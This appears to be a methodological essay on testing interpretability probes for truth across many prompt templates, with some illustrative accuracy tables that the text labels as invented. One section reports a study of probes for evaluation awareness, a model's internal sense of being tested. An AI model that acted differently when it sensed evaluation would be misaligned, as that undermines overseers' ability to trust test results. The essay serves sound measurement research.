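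Changing one feature at a time can miss failures caused by a combination of features. A probe might fail only when the statement is unfinished and ends in "good" or "bad". Testing every combination of two options for each of the four features takes 16 templates. With 1,000 reviews and two texts per pair, that comes to 32,000 texts, which is practical for most models.

Everything else should stay fixed, including the reviews, the token and the number of random starting points. The layer needs particular care, because Poulis and colleagues found that the layer that most clearly separates true and false statements varies by task. One can choose a layer in advance or report results for all layers. Using labels to pick the best layer for each template would make the templates look more alike than they are.

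### Training on each template and testing on the others

The main test is to train a separate probe on each template and evaluate every probe on all the templates. Reviews used for training under one template should not appear in the test set under another, because the probe would then be tested on reviews it was trained on, with only the template wording changed.

Here are invented accuracies, in per cent, for four templates. The researcher chose each probe's sign on its training template and kept it for the whole row.

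| Trained on | Question | Reworded question | Statement | Negated statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 86 | 84 | 68 | 22 |
| Reworded question | 85 | 86 | 66 | 24 |
| Statement | 70 | 69 | 83 | 17 |
| Negated statement | 25 | 24 | 20 | 81 |

The four cells on the diagonal, where the training and test templates match, average 84%, while the other twelve average 48%. A paper that used the same template for training and testing would report a figure near 84%.

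In the table, rewording the question barely lowers accuracy, while moving between a question and a statement lowers it by about 15 points. All the figures far below 50% involve the negated statement, which suggests that the probes track whether the label word matches the review's sentiment. That match is the same as truth unless the template contains "not".

The sign has to be the same for all templates, because choosing it separately in each cell would raise the average for held-out templates to 76% and hide the failure on negation. A few labelled examples from one template are enough to choose the sign.

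Testing on a new template also requires choosing which averages to subtract when normalising the activations. Subtracting the new template's own averages tests whether the probe's direction still separates true from false statements. It is a harder test to keep the training template's averages, because this shows whether the finished probe would work on a single text in the new wording. A paper should state which averages it used.

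### What the mean hides

Suppose that two probes have the following accuracies (again invented) on two question templates and two statement templates:

| Probe | Question 1 | Question 2 | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Mean | Standard deviation | Range | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 84 | 62 | 60 | 72.75 | 13.6 | 25 | 60 |
| B | 74 | 73 | 72 | 73 | 73 | 0.8 | 2 | 72 |

The means are practically equal, but probe A is 11 points better on both question templates, and probe B is 10 to 13 points better on both statement templates. A paper that used only one template would have reported a clear winner, but which probe won would have depended on the template.

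Someone who will only ever use the two questions should choose probe A, but someone who can't predict the wording should probably choose B, because its worst-case accuracy is 72%, compared with 60% for A. The mean isn't enough to make either choice, so a paper should also report the spread, the range and the worst case, and preferably the accuracy on every template.

A probe can be equally accurate under two templates and still give different answers for individual reviews, so it also helps to report how many reviews get the same answer under all templates.

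The usual error bars are misleading here because they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of templates. If all four accuracies for probe A come from the same 400 reviews, the uncertainty from the choice of reviews is at most about 4 points either side of the mean. The uncertainty from the choice of templates is much larger. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of how a model's behaviour changes during training, includes this uncertainty with a nested bootstrap: it draws templates at random with replacement, then draws items within each template, and repeats this ten thousand times. For probe A, drawing only the templates already gives a 95% interval from about 61% to 84.5%.

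With so few templates, the interval is rough. The experiments in *Copying Before Suppression* have only three or four groups of templates, so the paper reports intervals from resampling items as well as the nested intervals. This is good practice for probes too, provided that each interval is clearly labeled.

Picking the template with the highest accuracy on labelled data overstates how well the method works with a typical template. If accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, as they did for CCS in the original experiments, the best of nine templates will on average be almost 5 points above the mean. The selection also uses labels, so the result is no longer unsupervised. A researcher who uses 100 labels to choose a template should report this and compare the result with a supervised probe trained on the same 100 labels.

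### Splitting the variance

Generalizability theory is a branch of measurement theory for scores that depend on how one measures, such as exam marks that depend on the examiner. Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972. Researchers use it to estimate how much each source contributes to the variation in a set of scores, and then to predict how reliable a different measurement design would be.

When models are ranked by the accuracy of their truth probes, a template can distort the ranking by raising one model's accuracy and lowering another's. This is called an interaction between model and template. A template that lowers every model's accuracy equally doesn't affect the ranking. Model and item can interact in a similar way, since different reviews are hard for different models.

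With k templates and n items, the reliability of the comparison is

Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/kn)

Here σ²_m is the variance of the models' true averages, σ²_mw is the variance of the model-by-template interaction, σ²_mi is the variance of the model-by-item interaction, and σ²_res is the remaining variance. Reliability ranges from 0, where none of the observed differences between models are real, to 1, where all of them are. A common target is 0.80.

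Suppose the variance is 4 between models, 16 for the model-by-template interaction and 400 for the model-by-item interaction, ignoring the remainder. The model-by-item variance is large because a single answer is either right or wrong, but averaging over 400 items reduces it to 1.

| Templates | Items | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 4 / (4 + 16 + 1) | 0.19 |
| 10 | 400 | 4 / (4 + 1.6 + 1) | 0.61 |
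| 1 | 4,000 | 4 / (4 + 16 + 0.1) | 0.20 |
| 18 | 4,000 | 4 / (4 + 0.89 + 0.1) | 0.80 |

Using ten templates helps a lot, while collecting ten times as many items barely helps because the template's contribution stays at 16. But with 400 items, even an unlimited number of templates would only approach 0.80, so a high target may require more items as well as more templates.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks scored by a language model. Running more items is a common response to noise, but it doesn't reduce one part of the error. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that scoring the same responses again with a fixed prompt measures the effect of random sampling but not of wording. For probes, the equivalent mistake would be to train CCS from 50 random starting points on one template and treat the narrow spread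 as evidence of a robust result.

The formula also works for comparing methods on one model, with methods in place of models. In the example of probes A and B, the variance between the methods is close to zero and nearly all the variation is interaction, so the comparison of their means has almost no reliability.

### Noël's experiment with 36 templates

Noël (2026) applied this kind of analysis to probes in the August preprint *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*. The probes were for evaluation awareness, a model's internal representation of whether it is being tested, rather than for truth. Noël built the directions from labelled sets of prompts, and the main results come from four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

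A direction here is the average activation on texts framed as a test minus the average on texts framed as ordinary use. For example, one test framing describes human supervisors watching the session, and one ordinary framing describes an application passing on a user's request. Noël wrote six framings of each kind and paired each test framing with each ordinary framing to make 36 templates, all containing the same tasks. A model's score is the distance of the AUROC from 0.5 on 400 separate items, at the layer where this distance is largest.

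Researchers have used such scores to study whether larger models are more aware of being tested. In Noël's data, the answer depends on the template. When one test framing was paired with each of three ordinary framings, the correlations between score and the logarithm of model size were +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Across all 36 templates, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. Two earlier studies reported trends in opposite directions, and both of their correlations fall within the range Noël found.

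A correlation over four models is weak evidence. Noël calculates that if the sign of each correlation were a coin toss, all six test framings would show both signs with a probability of about 0.83. Better evidence comes from estimating each template's trend separately on two halves of the 400 items. The two estimates correlated at 0.78 across the 36 templates, so the trend under a given template is largely reproducible, but it depends on the template.

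Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. The reliability of a comparison with one template and one sample of items was 0.018. More items could raise this to at most 0.021, and more templates to at most 0.54.

The 0.8% should not be taken as typical. When Noël repeated the analysis on other families, the models' share was 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2, which included models with up to 32 billion parameters. In every family, though, the interaction between model and template was larger than the differences between models.

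The directions also changed with the template. Two directions from the same template but different halves of the items had an average cosine similarity of 0.9995, while two from different templates had an average of 0.37. The first figure is so high partly because of the design. Every task gets the same two framings, so the difference between the framings is nearly the same each time, and a single task recovers the direction with a similarity of 0.99. On another study's data, in which the items vary more, the similarity between halves was 0.93, and a single item gave only 0.14. Ying and colleagues also showed that a low plain cosine similarity between two truth probes does not necessarily mean that they classify differently.

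Some of the variation came from the analysis code rather than the wording. Noël wrote 12 versions of the code, all consistent with one published description, and the choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the total variance, more than any other single source. The versions differed in details such as which layers to search, whether to drop tokens that contain only spaces, whether to shorten long prompts, and how to encode line breaks. At one point in the project, changing only the line breaks changed the sign of a main result. A methods section is therefore not enough to repeat such an experiment, and a paper should also publish its code and the exact token sequences.

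Noël's score measures how far the AUROC is from 0.5, so an AUROC of 0.2 counts the same as one of 0.8. This follows earlier work, but it amounts to choosing a new sign for every template and layer. Readers therefore can't tell from the results how often a template reverses a direction, which matters for truth probes.

### Controls for what a score means

Testing on many templates shows whether a result is stable, but not whether the probe detects truth, because a probe can track a different feature just as consistently across templates. Several controls give a score to compare with the probe's, and they are most informative when run separately on each template.

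**Random directions.** Comparing a probe with random directions, under the same normalisation and sign choice, rules out the possibility that almost any direction would have scored as well. Noël gives an approximation for how well a random direction does:

d′² ≈ |δ|² / tr(Σ)

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

Here δ is the difference between the two classes' mean activations, tr(Σ) is the within-class variance summed over all dimensions, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If |δ|² is a tenth of tr(Σ), then d′ is 0.32 and the AUROC is about 0.59. In Noël's data, the formula predicted 0.57 for an average layer, and the observed value was 0.60. Picking the best of many layers raises the AUROC further, so a trained probe has to beat random directions whose best layer was picked from the same set.

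A supervised probe can be tested by shuffling its training labels at random and training it again. If the score stays high, it depends little on what the labels mean. Noël ran a version of this test on data that Manek had released with an earlier study of evaluation awareness, randomly swapping which text in each pair was labeled as the test. Across eight combinations of model and prompt format, the directions found with shuffled labels reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. The published scores clearly beat this control for one of the four models when the prompt was in the system message, and for two others when it was in the user's message.

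An unsupervised probe doesn't use labels in training, so one shuffles the scoring labels instead. This shows how much accuracy comes from choosing the better sign and the best layer. With 400 items and 30 layers to choose from, accuracy could reach about 56% without any real signal.

One can repeat the "Banana" and "Shed" test on one's own data by adding one of the two words, chosen at random, to the end of each prompt. If the probe then separates the prompts by the added word instead of by truth, it was finding truth only because no stronger feature was present. Passing the test rules out only distractors of about the same strength in the same position, so it makes sense to also try the word before the question, and to try a stated opinion.

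**Swapped label words.** A dataset can include both "Is this review positive?" and "Is this review negative?", so that the correct answer for each review switches between "yes" and "no". A truth probe should do well on both questions. Another probe might detect only whether the answer and the review have the same sentiment, treating "yes" as positive. It would do well on the first question and get the second backwards. Scoring the two questions together, using the same sign for both, distinguishes these probes.

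### A floor from the wording alone

The last control uses no language model. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, October 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, trains simple classifiers on counts of words, word pairs and short character sequences, using the same training and test sets as the probe. If the probe is no more accurate than the best of these classifiers, its accuracy gives no evidence that the language model contributed anything.

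Garg applied this to the datasets of true and false statements that Marks and Tegmark used for supervised probes in 2023. On most of them the floor was close to chance: 46% for which country a city is in, 53% for facts about companies, and 62% for a set of common claims. But on the two datasets that compare numbers, one with "larger than" statements and one with "smaller than" statements, the floor was 97% to 99%. This is probably because a statement that one number is larger than another is unlikely to be true if it contains a word pair such as "than ninety". High probe accuracy on those two datasets is therefore not evidence of a truth direction.

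Testing the probe on a different dataset is a better test, because wording cues often don't carry over. The table compares the floor with the published accuracies of supervised probes on two Llama-2 models.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons (larger and smaller) | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| City facts and their negations | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
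| City facts | Negated city facts | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The first two rows are strong evidence that these probes detect more than wording. Garg expresses this as the share of the available room that the probe uses:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor) = (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94

In the other two rows, the cue reverses, so a classifier that has learned which number words go with a true "larger than" statement gets every "smaller than" statement wrong. If Garg had chosen a new sign for the test set, this classifier would have scored 100% without using a language model, and the probe on the 13-billion-parameter model would have scored 93% instead of 7%.

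In sentiment datasets, the label word is the same in every x+, so the natural floor for contrast pairs is a classifier that reads the review and predicts which half of the pair is true. Words like "loved" and "boring" will make this classifier quite accurate. A probe that scores 85% on film reviews may therefore be detecting sentiment, and the dataset can't be used to tell whether it detects truth. An unsupervised probe that scores below the floor isn't necessarily bad, because the classifier is trained with labels, but the words in the review could explain the probe's accuracy.

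Noël's test set had the same weakness. A classifier based on word counts told its two classes apart with an AUROC of 0.993, mainly because one class consists of multiple-choice questions and the other of requests from real users.

### How many templates are enough

Researchers who evaluate language model outputs have dealt with this question for longer. As Messing reports, Sclar and colleagues found in 2024 that formatting alone could shift accuracy by 76 points. That same year, a large study by Mizrahi and colleagues found significant differences between rephrased prompts, and Polo and colleagues proposed PromptEval, a method for efficiently estimating the distribution of accuracies over many prompts.

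Later work suggests that part of this sensitivity came from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates. When they scored Gemma-2 on a science test by the probabilities it gave to the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged its written answers, the standard deviation was half a point.

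The claim that CCS halves prompt sensitivity rests on a comparison with zero-shot answers, which Burns and colleagues took from the probabilities of the label words. This kind of scoring exaggerated the effect of the template for Gemma-2. Some of the large zero-shot spread may therefore come from the scoring, and the advantage of CCS over a model that answers freely could be smaller. However, the models in that comparison were much older, and several could not have given usable free answers.

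Hua and colleagues also report that 12 templates gave results close to those from more than 100 on the science test. On MMLU, a benchmark of factual and academic questions, Messing attributes only 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score to prompts, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four variants. *Brittlebench* (2026) uses a broad set of changes that preserve meaning and finds that wording affects both the scores and the ranking of models. Messing cites it as attributing nearly half of the variance to wording. These results differ partly because the studies used different kinds of prompts. If researchers include only mild rewordings, wording will account for little of the variance.

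For probes, Noël estimates that about 9 templates would give a reliability of 0.80 if models differ as much as published scores suggest. The estimate from the OLMo-2 data is 10. The measured differences between the Qwen2.5 models were so small that no number of templates would be enough. Treating the 36 templates as a plain list also overstates the design's reliability, giving 0.63 instead of the 0.26 found when the calculation accounts for the templates combining only six framings of each kind.

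The formula also applies to truth probes, but these numbers do not. In Noël's experiment the framings create the contrast, so changing them changes what the direction measures. Both halves of a contrast pair use the same template, and normalisation removes part of the template's effect. The original CCS results give a rough idea of the difference. Average accuracy across the five models has a variance of about 86, and the variance across templates is about 11. Even if all the template variance were interaction, the reliability with one template would be about 86/(86 + 11) = 0.89.

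That figure is higher than it would be for similar models, because the five models were of very different kinds, and it also benefits from each probe having trained on all the templates. If the variance between models were only 4, the same template variance would give a reliability of 4/(4 + 11) = 0.27. Messing recommends a small pilot, which can estimate the variances for the models one wants to compare. The pilot needs more than a few templates, since *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* warns that an estimate from three phrasings is imprecise.

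Finding the worst case takes more templates than estimating the mean. If a probe fails on one in ten reasonable wordings, ten randomly chosen templates have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of including none of those wordings. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 29 templates. About ten templates seem a sensible minimum for comparing averages, and about thirty if someone intends to rely on the probe under wordings they can't control. Both numbers assume templates of different kinds, because thirty paraphrases of one question would not reveal that a probe fails on statements.
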